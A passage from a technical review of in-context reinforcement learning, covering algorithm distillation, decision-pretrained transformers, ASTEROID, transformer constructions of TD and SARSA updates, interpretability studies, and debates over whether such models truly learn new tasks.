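Even with perfect labels, DPT's training contexts may differ from those it is used on, because it typically trains on random play, while its online context consists of its own play. In theory this difference doesn't matter if the training data cover every possible history, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. With five actions, there are about 95 trillion action sequences of 20 steps, and random play hardly ever produces the purposeful ones.

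*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* presents ASTEROID, which trains a model on histories it generates itself. In each round, the current model plays several episodes of a training task. An expert with access to the task's hidden details then plays the same task, and the model learns to predict the expert's actions, using the model's own episodes as context. The number of episodes in the context grows by one each round.

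In the paper's three-door example, the second model receives the first model's failures as context and learns to avoid a door that has just failed. The third model learns to combine information from two failures. After these rounds, the probability of opening the right door is 1/3 in the first episode, 2/3 in the second and 1 in the third.

The model never sees the hidden details, so its histories are compliant by construction, and the expert's actions are the right labels for posterior sampling. Ortega and colleagues had described this remedy for self-delusion in general terms. ASTEROID adds whole expert episodes as targets, so the model learns to act on one guess throughout an episode, as in the amended version of DPT, instead of reconsidering at every step.

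The paper also bounds how errors accumulate. Suppose a model trained on fixed contexts departs from posterior sampling with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per episode on those contexts. After its first departure, its history may look unlike anything in training. By episode $k$ there have been $k-1$ chances for this to happen, so the error in that episode can reach $k\varepsilon$. Over $K$ episodes the total is

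$$\varepsilon\,(1+2+\dots+K)=\varepsilon\,\frac{K(K+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of $K$. A model with an average error of $\varepsilon$ on its own histories has a total of at most $\varepsilon K$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 40 episodes, the bounds are 8.2 and 0.4, where 1 is the most that a single episode can cost. Both are upper limits, and a model trained on fixed contexts may do better than its bound. The first calculation is generous in another way, however, since it assumes that the fixed contexts came from posterior sampling, which resembles the model's own play much more than random data do.

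The experimental results are consistent with the direction of the theory. With the same amount of training data, ASTEROID beat DPT in grid worlds. On a task where a simulated four-legged robot had to find a hidden goal, DPT's success rate was close to zero because random movements almost never produced useful contexts. A real robot arm trained with ASTEROID picked up a cube without cameras or touch sensors. It tried to grasp at one spot, detected from its gripper's position that it had missed, and tried elsewhere. Its success rate was 40% higher than that of a model that had only imitated the expert, though this was measured in just ten trials.

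In a simulated task with only a wrist camera, ASTEROID found a peg and inserted it in about 78% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, which controlled the robot by writing short programs, succeeded in about 50%. Even with full information, Claude succeeded in only 65% of attempts, so weaker exploration explains only part of the gap.

To achieve these gains, ASTEROID needs an expert for every training task and an environment in which the unfinished model can practise, whereas DPT can learn from a fixed data set. DPT can also be adapted to continuous movements, despite its failure with the four-legged robot. Polubarov and colleagues extended it to many kinds of tasks at once and outperformed earlier large AD models. They used *flow matching*, which trains a network to turn random noise into samples from a desired distribution. Sampling matters for exploration because a robot that might need to reach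 either left or right should choose one side, but a model that predicts a single best value would reach between them.

### Information that no expert would seek

Even exact posterior sampling is not the best way to explore, because it only takes actions that would be optimal in some task. Wang and colleagues' bandit had an eleventh arm that gave little reward but revealed which of the other ten was best. An expert who already knows the best arm never pulls the eleventh, so it never appears as a label, and an ideal DPT gives it zero probability. RL², trained on reward, learned to pull it first. ASTEROID shares DPT's limitation because its labels also come from experts.

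A model with accurate Q-values over whole histories could learn to pull the eleventh arm, because the value of that pull includes the higher payoffs that the resulting information makes possible later. It would explore without random sampling, but only if its logs contained such pulls and the rewards that followed them.

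## What the trained networks compute

A posterior sampler and an imitation of A3C are both defined by which actions they take in each context, and many different calculations can produce the same actions. In Dark Room, one network might estimate a value for every cell and move towards higher values, while another might look up the coordinates of the last reward and move there. The two networks could make identical moves in an open room but different moves if a wall blocked the way.

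There are three separate questions about what happens inside a network: whether a transformer can represent a given RL algorithm, whether training produces weights that implement it, and what a particular trained network does. Answering one rarely settles the others. For example, the network of Duan and colleagues could represent the Gittins rule, but training on reward had not produced weights that implement it.

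### Which algorithms fit into a transformer

In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin and colleagues construct weights with which a transformer closely approximates three standard algorithms: LinUCB and Thompson sampling for linear bandits, and UCB-VI for tasks with a limited number of states. UCB-VI estimates rewards and transition probabilities from counts, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and uses the estimates and bonus to compute values.

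LinUCB shows why attention suits this kind of work. The rule needs an estimate of the weights $w$ that turn an arm's features into its mean payoff. One can find the estimate by starting from zero and repeating the step

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\Big(\sum_i (r_i - \langle w, x_i\rangle)\,x_i - \lambda w\Big)$$

where $x_i$ are the features of the arm pulled at time $i$, $r_i$ is the payoff, $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is a small penalty on large weights. Each step is a sum over past pulls, and each term depends on an inner product. An attention layer computes sums of this form, so a stack of layers can carry out a series of steps. Lin and colleagues use an accelerated version that needs fewer layers. For Thompson sampling, the network also has to produce random draws with the right spread, which requires the square root of a matrix, and further layers approximate that.

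The constructions and the theorem on imitation together give regret bounds. If a transformer can approximate LinUCB and the training set is large enough for the size of the network, the transformer that best fits LinUCB's logs will have nearly as little regret as LinUCB. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same framework for tasks that change over time.

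These bounds apply to the best-fitting network. They don't show that gradient descent will find that network, or that its internal computation matches the construction. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) object that the construction is overly complicated and that there is no evidence that any training procedure would produce it.

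### Temporal-difference learning in an attention layer

Wang, Blaser and colleagues offer a simpler construction for a more basic problem, estimating how good each state is under a fixed policy. The *value* of a state is the discounted sum of the rewards that the policy can expect from there on. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* estimates values by comparing successive predictions. When the agent moves from state $s$ to $s'$ and receives the reward $r$, the TD error is

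$$\delta = r + \gamma v(s') - v(s)$$

A positive error means that things went better than $v(s)$ predicted, so the learner raises $v(s)$. If $v(s)$ is a weighted sum $\langle w, \phi(s)\rangle$ of the state's features, one update over $n$ logged transitions is

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i \delta_i\,\phi_i$$

with step size $\alpha$, where $\phi_i$ are the features of the state in which transition $i$ starts.

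In the construction, each transition is one token with three parts: the features $\phi_i$, the discounted features $\gamma\phi_i'$ of the next state, and a number $y_i$ that starts out as the reward. A final token contains the features of the state to evaluate, with zeros in the other two parts. Each layer leaves the features alone and changes only the numbers:

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i y_i\,\langle \phi_i,\ \gamma\phi_j' - \phi_j\rangle$$

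This is an attention layer in which $\phi_i$ is the key, $\gamma\phi_j'-\phi_j$ the query and $y_i$ the value. It differs from an ordinary layer only in that the scores don't pass through a softmax, so they can be negative. Researchers call this variant *linear attention*.

The layer performs a TD update on weights $w$ that do not appear anywhere in the network. The TD error of transition $j$ is $r_j + \langle w, \gamma\phi_j'-\phi_j\rangle$. At first $w$ is zero, so the error equals the reward, which is the starting value of $y_j$. The update adds $\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i y_i\phi_i$ to $w$. This increment changes the error of transition $j$ by its inner product with $\gamma\phi_j'-\phi_j$, and the layer adds exactly that amount to $y_j$. After every layer, $y_j$ is therefore the current TD error of transition $j$, and the final token contains the negative of the estimated value.

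Suppose the context records one transition from state A to state B with no reward, and one from B to the end of the episode with a reward of 1. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha/n = 0.5$, and let each state have its own feature. The correct values are then 0.9 for A and 1 for B.

| | TD error, A to B | TD error, B to end | Estimated value of A | Estimated value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
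| After layer 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After layer 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After layer 3 | 0.34 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

The reward affects the estimate for B in the first layer and the estimate for A only in the second. A network that works this way needs at least as many layers as there are transitions between a state and the reward.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues show that a 15-layer transformer estimates values more accurately as the context gets longer, on average over 300 random tasks with different states, rewards and policies. They also trained transformers with linear attention to estimate values on many random tasks. The weights consistently converged to ones that implement TD, even though the training didn't require a particular method and the same architecture can represent others, such as the residual gradient method. The theoretical explanation is incomplete. For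 a single layer, they prove that weights of the TD form keep that form as training continues, but not that training will reach it.

This is good evidence that temporal-difference (TD) learning can arise without being explicitly specified, in favourable conditions. Each token paired a state with its successor, so the network didn't have to learn which observations belong together. The training signal was a TD error, and the task was to evaluate a given policy, so the network never had to choose an action. Algorithm distillation (AD) differs on all of these points.

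The construction also keeps every logged transition in the context, which is unnecessary, at least for evaluating a policy. In *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026) calculate how many tokens a linear-attention network needs to reproduce the first $L$ TD estimates exactly. Each estimate is a sum of the reward expected at the next step, the discounted reward expected at the step after that, and so on. Each of these terms is a vector with one entry per state, and the required number of tokens is the number of linearly independent vectors among them. In one comparison with 2,000 transitions between 24 states, 12 tokens were enough for 30 TD steps and took up 2.5 kilobytes, compared with 383 kilobytes for the construction of Wang, Blaser and colleagues. If the network has only $m$ tokens, fewer than it needs, the error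 shrinks roughly in proportion to $\gamma^m$.

### From evaluating a policy to improving it

RL algorithms also have to change the policy. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extends the constructions to two algorithms that do, SARSA and actor-critic. SARSA applies the TD update to the values of state-action pairs and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic methods, which include A3C, adjust a policy and a value estimate together.

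The network is a single layer of linear attention. It receives a short trajectory and an extra token containing the current weights $w$ of the value estimate, and it returns the updated weights. For SARSA, the attention score between a logged transition and the extra token equals the TD error $\delta_i$, and the value vector is $\alpha\phi_i$, so the layer's output is exactly the sum the update requires. The rest of the algorithm runs outside the network, in a program that uses the new weights to choose actions, records the next trajectory, and feeds the weights and trajectory back in.

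Liang and Lai also prove a result about training. The loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the weights that the real SARSA update would have produced. If the network starts close enough to a correct solution, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges to one at an exponential rate. The proof assumes that:

- features, rewards and weights are bounded;
- the value weights $w$ in the training examples vary in every direction;
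- the trajectories are varied enough for a mistake in any relevant part of the network to affect the output;
- mistakes in one part of the network don't largely cancel mistakes in another.

Liang and Lai consider these conditions mild and check them numerically for their own tasks. Requiring a close start is more restrictive, but in the experiments, training worked even when the relevant parts of the network started from small random numbers. After training on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions, the weights matched the construction almost perfectly. On 100 new tasks, the returns of the frozen network and the real algorithm rose together and stayed slightly below the optimum.

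Networks with other kinds of attention matched the teacher less consistently. A layer with ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero, matched it with two heads but fell short with one. This makes sense because the TD error can be negative, and two heads can represent any number $x$ as $\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)$. Softmax attention, the standard choice in transformers, also fell short. The actor-critic network's input included terms that describe how each policy parameter affects the probability of the chosen action. When Liang and Lai replaced these terms with raw features, the network no longer learned the exact update.

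The training signal here is much more informative than AD's. The network is given the teacher's internal parameters before each update and learns to predict their values afterwards, so the target almost specifies the calculation. An AD model is given only actions and rewards. Its source agents in the Dark environments were networks with three layers of 128 units, according to Laskin and colleagues, so they had more than 16,000 weights that never appear in the logs. A four-layer transformer is unlikely to reconstruct these weights and update them as A3C would. It more likely learned a simpler calculation that predicts similar actions.

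### Inside a decision-pretrained network

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) used decision pretraining to train a three-layer transformer on each of two families of navigation tasks inspired by rodent experiments, then examined the trained networks directly.

The first family consists of 5 × 5 gridworlds with a hidden reward. The network observes each cell as a random vector of ten numbers, rather than as coordinates as in Dark Room. The vectors change from task to task, but neighbouring cells have similar ones. The second family consists of tree-shaped mazes with seven levels, up to 127 positions and a reward at one of the endpoints. The agent can move to the left child, the right child or the parent, or stay put. The training mazes had some branches missing, while the test mazes were complete trees.

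The context is the log of a mostly random walk, with one token for each step, as in the original DPT. Fang and Rajan placed the query, which contains the agent's current state, at the end of the context, whereas Lee and colleagues had placed it at the beginning. This makes the network easier to analyse, because the causal mask prevents the memory tokens from attending to the query, so their contents don't depend on where the agent is now.

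In new gridworlds, the transformer came close to its best performance after a single rewarded visit in the log, even when it started six or more steps from the goal. Further rewards helped only a little. A deep Q-network and a table-based Q-learner that didn't have to learn to recognise states both did worse, though they were trained to convergence on the same logs. Fang and Rajan expected this gap, since only the transformer had been trained on similar tasks.

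The network also found shortcuts. In one test, the log contained only a roundabout path from the start to the goal. In over 60% of the simulations, the network took the shortest route instead, often through cells that did not appear in the log. A random policy would have taken the shortest route in 2%. The network therefore doesn't just repeat the path in the log, though doing so would have been enough in many simpler tests.

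In the tree mazes, the network's advantage over table-based Q-learning depended on the starting position. The two did about equally well from positions logged before the reward was found, but Q-learning did worse from positions visited only after the last reward. For those positions, the log contains only steps leading away from the reward. Q-learning passes values backwards along recorded steps, so these positions never acquire a value. The transformer had apparently learned that steps can be reversed.

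### Tests for value learning and planning

Fang and Rajan looked for signs of the two broad classes of RL algorithms. *Model-free* methods, such as TD learning, store estimates of how good states or actions are. *Model-based* methods use knowledge of the environment to work out a path.

The researchers looked for values using linear decoders, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a token's activations. They fitted the decoders on one set of environments and tested them on another. If decoding succeeds, the activations contain the information in a simple form, though the network may not use it.

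In the gridworld, the decoders predicted the value of the agent's current cell quite accurately when value was defined as falling exponentially with the number of moves to the goal. But they were more accurate when Fang and Rajan replaced the number of moves with the straight-line distance. The agent cannot move diagonally, so a cell two columns from the goal and a cell one column and one row away are both two moves from it and have the same value, although their straight-line distances are 2 and about 1.4. The activations thus seem to represent where the cells are, which lets the decoders predict value as a side effect.

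In the tree mazes, the decoders recovered usable values only within two or three steps of the reward, while travelling between endpoints can take twelve. Three layers of TD learning would produce a range of three steps, so the network might propagate a little value near the goal, but this would not be enough to guide the agent through the rest of the maze.

Planning would leave different traces. To work out a path when choosing an action, the network would have to consult the remembered steps between the current state and the goal. Fang and Rajan tested this in two ways:

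- **Attribution** measures how much each memory contributes to the score of the best action. They used integrated gradients, a method that adds up the effects of small changes as the input moves from a neutral baseline to its real content. Memories near the agent and near the goal contributed a lot, and those in between contributed little or nothing.
- **Attention masking** prevents the query from attending to all memories of a chosen state in a chosen layer. Blocking the states in the middle of the path did not make the predictions worse.

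Fang and Rajan conclude that the network uses neither value gradients nor path planning to make decisions, and that its strategy does not fit the usual categories of model-free and model-based methods. In earlier work on networks trained on reward, including the 2016 deep meta-reinforcement learning experiments, researchers had inferred a form of model-based planning from behaviour alone.

The evidence that the networks don't plan is strong for the moment of decision but weaker for the period before it. Masking cuts the direct connection from the query to a memory, but it doesn't stop the memory tokens from exchanging information with one another beforehand. Attribution could in principle detect such indirect effects, but the baseline removed only the actions from the memories, not the states, so it measures only what the recorded actions contribute. A network could connect remembered steps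 into a route before the query arrives without either test detecting it. Fang and Rajan's own account of the strategy in the tree mazes includes something like this.

### Two strategies for two kinds of maze

In the gridworld, the network seems to build a map and calculate a direction. As the context grows, the activations for different cells become arranged like the grid, whether or not the log contains a reward. Activations for the same cell also become similar across environments, even though the observations there have nothing in common. By the second layer, a decoder can recover the agent's row and column with a total error of less than one cell, as well as the angle from the agent to the goal. If the goal is three columns to the right and two rows up, the angle is about 34 degrees and the network can move right.

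The masking tests suggest that the network calculates this angle in the second layer. Blocking the query's attention had little effect in the first and third layers, but in the second, performance fell when the query couldn't attend to memories near the agent or the goal. Attention among the memory tokens mostly links nearby cells in the first layer and reaches further in the second, as one would expect if the network first joins neighbouring steps and then assembles them into a map.

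Following the angle to the goal explains the shortcuts, since an agent can calculate the angle without remembering a path. It also suggests that the agent would walk into any wall between it and the goal. Training never penalised this because the gridworlds had no inner walls.

In the tree mazes, where a direction would be useless, the network relies on the fact that the best move is usually back to the parent. In a complete tree of 127 positions, the only exceptions are the goal itself and the six positions on the way down to it from the root, where the best move is *left* or *right*. The network moves to the parent by default and needs to recognise only those six positions.

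Fang and Rajan propose that the network works by tagging memories. It would combine information across the memory tokens, starting from the reward, and mark the steps on the path between the root and the goal. When the query arrives, the network checks whether any marked memory involves the agent's current position. If none does, the agent moves to the parent. Otherwise the network reads the correct turn from the memory. For example, if the log contains a step from a position on the path up to its parent, and the reverse of that step is *right*, then an agent at the parent should turn right.

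Several results support this account. Decoders can recover both the tag and the reverse action from the memory tokens. When Fang and Rajan let the last layer's query attend only to memories of the agent's current position, the output didn't change, even when they allowed only the tagged ones, whether the recorded step led towards the goal or away from it. When they allowed only the untagged ones, the predictions got worse. The tags also seem to spread through the layers. Decoding improves first for the memories closest to the goal and farthest from it, then for those in between, where the network must connect more steps to tell whether a memory is on the path.

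In both mazes, then, a memory token stores both a record of what happened and results that the network has calculated from other memories for use when it has to act. The tagging procedure resembles planning backwards from the goal in advance and saving the results. Whether this counts as planning is partly a matter of definition, but it clearly differs from repeated value updates.

This account is a hypothesis about a few small networks. For each family of mazes, Fang and Rajan trained several networks and analysed the one that performed best in validation. Networks with twice as many layers showed a similar map of the tree and the same focus on memories near the agent and the goal, but they may not follow every step of the tagging strategy. The decoding results show that the angle is available to the network, not that the network uses it. A direct test would be to change the angle inside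 the activations and see whether the agent turns accordingly.

These networks' computations may not carry over to AD, because the networks were trained on optimal actions rather than learning histories. An AD model has to predict the actions of a learner that still makes mistakes, so it may need to represent that learner's skill level, which is of no use in decision pretraining. Fang and Rajan also used random walks to generate the logs in their tests, so the networks never had to explore. The analysis therefore doesn't address how a network's performance improves as its own attempts fill the context.

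### What is known about AD networks

The direct evidence of what AD itself computes comes from attention maps in the original paper. Laskin and colleagues plotted them for models from five training runs in an environment with 50-step episodes. Each model has one map from after 200 steps, when the context first fills, and another from after 1,900 steps, or 38 episodes. In both, the models attend to tokens from several episodes when predicting the next action.

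The attention maps fit the finding that AD needs a context of several episodes. They don't show what information the model takes from those episodes or whether its predictions depend on that information, since a token can receive a lot of attention and have little effect on the output. Laskin and colleagues did not report masking tests like those of Fang and Rajan.

If each layer performed one step of TD learning, the four-layer AD models could carry information about a reward only to states within four steps of it. In Dark Room, a goal in a corner is eight steps from the start. If AD walks straight to such goals, it cannot be relying on this form of TD learning alone. It could use a different calculation that carries the information further in each layer, or it could look up where the last reward was. Building in n-gram heads, which look up earlier visits, helps AD, but this does not show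 that ordinary AD models learn to do the same.

In his undated project plan, *Algorithm Distillation Interpretability*, Víctor Levoso Fernández proposed reverse-engineering AD models to find out whether they do RL in context or something simpler. The plan was to train small models on toy tasks and adapt existing tools for inspecting transformers, with the software Joseph Bloom had built for *Decision Transformer Interpretability* as a possible starting point. He particularly wanted to test Sam Marks's suggestion that AD explores by imitating an incompetent RL agent whenever it has no better information, and to see whether this changes with the size of the model and the number of tasks.

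There appear to be no published results from this project, nor any other study that traces the circuits of a network trained by AD. The methods of Fang and Rajan would suit the task. One could move the only reward in a Dark Room context to a different cell and see whether the agent goes there at once, as it would if it used a simple lookup, or shifts towards it over several episodes like the source agent. One could also test whether a decoder can recover the source agent's stage of training from the activations, since a model needs this information to continue a learner's progress but not to return to the last reward.

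## Whether the models learn new tasks or only locate a known kind of goal

In all 81 Dark Room tasks, the agent must find one fixed cell in the same empty grid, so the tasks differ only in the cell's coordinates. A model would do well by wandering until its context contains a reward and then returning to where the reward last appeared. Soon after Laskin and colleagues published algorithm distillation (AD), some readers objected that this rule could explain its success. On this view, the model learns during training what kind of goal to expect and uses its context only to find where the goal is.

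This *lookup rule* also explains why expert distillation (ED) failed. Every episode in an expert's log succeeds, so ED's training data has no examples of what to do after a failure. The trained model may pick one of the training goals and walk there in every episode. In Dark Room, the route from the centre to a randomly chosen cell passes over 4.5 of the 80 other cells on average. The model would therefore find the hidden goal in about one run in 18 and never in the rest, which fits ED's flat returns. AD's advantage over ED doesn't show that AD learned a general RL algorithm, because the lookup rule predicts the same advantage.

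The sceptics said they would change their minds if a model trained only on Dark Room could learn in context to do something quite different, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. They would take this as strong evidence that the network contains a fairly general RL algorithm.

### What the original tests can rule out

The simplest form of the lookup rule doesn't fit all of AD's results, even in Dark Room. In the test with prefilled contexts, an agent following the rule would have gone straight to the goal whenever the context contained a reward. AD instead took longer to become near-optimal when the play it started from was worse. The sceptics allowed for this by adding that the model plays worse the more its context looks like a beginner's play. Under this corrected rule, the model has to estimate the skill of the play in its context as well as look up a place, but that still wouldn't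 help it with a different kind of task.

Dark Key-to-Door is harder to explain with the lookup rule. After a successful episode, the last reward in the context is at the door. An agent that followed the rule literally would start the next episode by walking to the door, which gives no reward without the key. AD came close to the maximum return of 2, so it must have used more than the last reward.

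A small extension of the rule would be enough, however. The agent could keep visiting the cells where rewards have appeared until it has received both rewards, without knowing which cell comes first. Suppose it walks to the door, then to the key, then back to the door. No two cells of a 9 × 9 grid are more than 16 steps apart, so this route takes at most 48 steps, and an episode lasts 50. Because the rewards don't shrink with time, the detour still earns the full return. AD's high return therefore doesn't show that it learned to visit the key before the door. The number of steps it took to reach the door would be more informative.

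In the *adversarial bandit*, which has ten arms and 100 pulls, the test tasks came from a different distribution than the training tasks. The reward was more likely to be under the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training, and under the even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. AD was trained on logs of UCB. Both AD and RL² learned new bandits from the training distribution. On the reversed bandits, AD performed nearly as well as UCB, while RL² and ED failed to learn.

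A model that had memorised where rewards usually lie would have done badly in this test. AD did well, as one would expect from an accurate copy of UCB, which ignores the arms' numbers and chooses using only how often each arm has been pulled and the rewards it gave. For RL², by contrast, trying the odd-numbered arms first worked well in training. AD's robustness here probably comes from its source algorithm, and if that algorithm had favoured odd-numbered arms, AD would have learned to favour them too.

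The bandit result is good evidence against a memorised list of likely goals, but weaker evidence against lookup in general. Rewards under even arms were rare in training but did occur, so the test changed how common each situation was without introducing a new kind of task. A bandit version of the lookup rule also performs reasonably well. Suppose two arms give rewards with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, and a player repeats an arm after a reward and switches after a failure. The player leaves the better arm after one pull in ten and the worse arm after three in ten, so in the long run three quarters of the pulls go to the better arm. The regret is about 5 per 100 pulls, half that of choosing arms at random. UCB's regret per pull would keep shrinking while this player's stayed the same, but 100 pulls are too few to show the difference clearly.

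### From identifying tasks to learning them

*Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. In *task memorization*, a model does well on its training tasks from the start but fails on others. In *task identification*, it improves as it sees more examples, but only on tasks very similar to its training tasks. A *general-purpose learning algorithm* also improves on tasks that differ significantly from them. The sceptics believe that AD has reached only task identification.

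Kirsch first studied the difference between learning a new task and identifying a known one in image classification. A transformer received labelled images in its context and had to label the next one. Kirsch made many tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by multiplying the images' pixels by a random matrix and shuffling the labels. Models trained on few tasks memorised them, while those trained on more learned to identify which task they were given. Only large enough models trained on at least 8,192 tasks could learn new ones, and these models also improved on images from collections they had never seen.

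The table compares how often a model trained only on MNIST correctly labelled the hundredth image after 99 examples with how often a network that learned from the same examples by ordinary gradient descent did. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Images | Transformer, weights fixed | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% |
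| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Small colour photographs | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers | 14.6% | 10.2% |

A transformer can therefore acquire a learning method that works on unfamiliar data, although this one achieved little on photographs and house numbers. The ability can take a long time to appear. In one run, the training loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Training on more tasks lengthened this plateau, while using the same labelling for part of each training batch removed it. A model that only identifies tasks may thus have had too few tasks or too little training. But classification is easier than RL in that the model receives its examples and doesn't have to find them by exploring.

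Kirsch then extended the idea to RL, using a method close to AD. PPO agents learned to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and a transformer learned to predict the actions of later, better versions of the agent from the behavior of earlier ones. A transformer trained only on plain Ant data did not transfer to very different robots. Kirsch therefore multiplied Ant's observations and motor commands by many random matrices, so that the model couldn't rely on its inputs having a fixed meaning or its commands having a fixed effect.

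After this training, the frozen model improved with practice on three other machines: a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target, a two-legged runner, and a cart that balances a pole. Of the experiments with AD-style training, this one is closest to the test the sceptics proposed. The machines differ in body, number of motors and task, so a model that could only find a rewarded location would improve little.

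However, the model tended to learn from fewer steps than PPO but soon stopped improving and ended with much lower returns. These tasks also give graded rewards, so the model could make progress by repeating commands that were followed by higher rewards. This would be a general learning rule, but it doesn't involve searching for a rare reward, which Dark Room requires.

In a simpler experiment, Kirsch trained a model to make Ant run forward or backward, depending on the task. The model had to work out the direction from its rewards. It usually did, but in some runs it settled on the wrong direction and kept going. Kirsch suspects its later actions depended on the states it had already visited, not on the rewards. This looks like latching, in which a model treats its own early actions as evidence about the task. A model trained only on the forward task didn't learn the backward one at all.

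### Larger families of tasks

If general learning needs thousands of different tasks, AD's original environments may have been too narrow to produce it. *XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) records PPO agents learning 28,876 tasks in a grid world full of objects. Each task has a goal and up to nine hidden rules. For example, putting two objects next to each other may replace them with a new object that the agent needs. The data contain more than 100 billion steps and took 50,000 GPU hours to collect. A smaller dataset covers 10,000 tasks that have goals but no hidden rules.

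Returning to the last rewarded position helps little here because the objects move to random positions at the start of every episode. The agent has to remember which objects matter and what they do. After training on the smaller set, AD's average return on 1,024 unseen tasks rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes. The PPO agents in the data had reached about 0.92 by the end of their training, so AD closed about a fifth of the gap. With the larger set, it reached a similar level sooner. This improvement is evidence of in-context learning that remembering a location cannot explain, but the learning is weak.

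AD also struggled with many-rule tasks from its own training set, so the problem isn't only generalization. One possible cause is the short context window. The longest had a length of 4,096, which covers at most about 3% of the 121,856 steps in each history in the large set. Another is how the data was collected. PPO couldn't solve the hardest tasks from scratch, so Nikulin and colleagues first trained one agent on 65,000 tasks with the rules visible, then fine-tuned it on each task with the rules hidden. Many of the recorded histories therefore start with high rewards and may show little improvement.

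The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) didn't learn in context even on the simplest tasks. Nikulin and colleagues attribute this to the agent's limited view, a patch of 5 × 5 cells. The unseen tasks were fairly close to the training tasks, since they combined the same types of rules and goals, with the same actions and observations, in a single room.

*Vintix* covers a much wider range of bodies but far fewer tasks. One part of its training data comes from 11 simulated machines. The simplest is a pole on a cart, with four numbers per observation and one motor, and the most complex is a humanoid, with 348 numbers and 17 motors. Each machine has between 5 and 15 histories of a million steps. Such data can teach one network to control many bodies, but 11 machines may be too few to teach it how to learn to control a new one. That would fit a result in its successor, *Vintix II*, where Polubarov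 and colleagues reported that large AD models showed limited generalization.

### Unfamiliar teammates

A task can also be new because the agent has a different partner, which changes how the world responds to the agent's actions. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, studied this in a simulated kitchen where two cooks prepare and deliver dishes together. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, the required recipe changes after each correct delivery, and wrong deliveries reduce the score.

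The training histories came from PPO agents that learned to work with 80 partners, which were also trained with RL. The test partners were hand-written programs of four types, ranging from one that contributes very little to one that works well on its own. The model played 100 episodes with each partner, whose policy stayed the same. The table shows the mean returns.

| Test | AD | DPT | Random play |
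|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

AD and DPT did no better than random play overall, and their returns stayed flat in almost all settings. In one familiar kitchen with the least helpful type of partner, AD averaged −18 and DPT −23.4, while random play scored 0. Since the game penalises wrong deliveries, the models were probably following a learned routine that didn't suit the situation.

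However, the averages depend heavily on the partner. In most of the familiar kitchens, the most capable type earned about 40 with any teammate, and at least 35 even with a random one. With the two least helpful types, every method scored close to zero in most kitchens. It's hard to tell the methods apart from these pairings. The wider kitchens are more informative because the scores vary more, but the models didn't reliably improve there either.

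As remedies, Jing and colleagues tried contexts of up to 10,000 steps, larger networks, a recurrent memory, and the partner's actions as extra input. None of these produced steady improvement, and neither did training the model to maximise return. The models also failed to adapt to new partners of the same kind as in training, so the distance between training and test tasks cannot fully explain the result. AD may never have learned in context in this game. DPT's result is harder to interpret because the loss that Jing and colleagues give for it uses expert trajectories as context, which would make it similar to ED and vulnerable to the same failure.

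### When the task changes

In all these experiments, the task stays the same while the model learns it. Run and Ding (2026) argue in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that success on unseen tasks doesn't show whether a model can cope with a task that changes partway through. After a change, some of the evidence in the context is out of date, and more context can make the model's decisions worse.

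Suppose arm 1 of a two-armed bandit gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and arm 2 does so with probability 0.2. A player pulls arm 1 fifty times, and then the two probabilities swap. If the player keeps pulling arm 1 and averages all its rewards, the average takes about 50 more pulls to fall to 0.5, and each of those pulls gives 0.6 less expected reward than arm 2 would. If the player averages only the last 20 pulls, the fall to 0.5 takes about 10.

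A short window can therefore help when tasks change. If the goal in Dark Room moved, an agent using the lookup rule with a four-episode window would keep returning to the old cell for about four episodes, until the old rewards left its context, and then start searching again. A model with a longer memory would have to ignore the old rewards while they were still in its context. Standard AD training includes no examples of this, because each history comes from a single task.

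Run and Ding suggest measuring how quickly a model recovers after a change, whether it follows new evidence when old evidence in its context conflicts with it, and whether it can reuse what it learned if a previous task returns. They also describe a more basic test of whether a model uses its context, which gives the model the same observation with different contexts and checks whether its actions change for the better. The lookup rule would pass this test in Dark Room but might not pass the tests with changing tasks.

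### How much experience the model can use

The sceptics had a second objection, which would apply even if AD had learned a real RL algorithm. A model with fixed weights can learn only from what is in its context window. In Dark Room, one successful episode is enough to work out perfect play. In a large environment with random outcomes, the agent needs many observations of the same situation, and the early ones may leave the window before it has enough. The sceptics expected the abilities models gain in context to remain negligible compared with what they learn during training.

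The objection has most force when an environment contains a lot of detail that is specific to the task. Suppose that every move in Dark Room had its own unknown chance of failing, different in each task. Estimating a chance of about one half with a standard error of five percentage points takes 100 attempts, so testing all five actions in all 81 cells would take roughly 40,500 steps. The AD model of Ma and colleagues has a window of 80 steps. If the chance of failing were the same for every move, 100 steps would be enough, and if it were also the same in every task, the model could store it in its weights.

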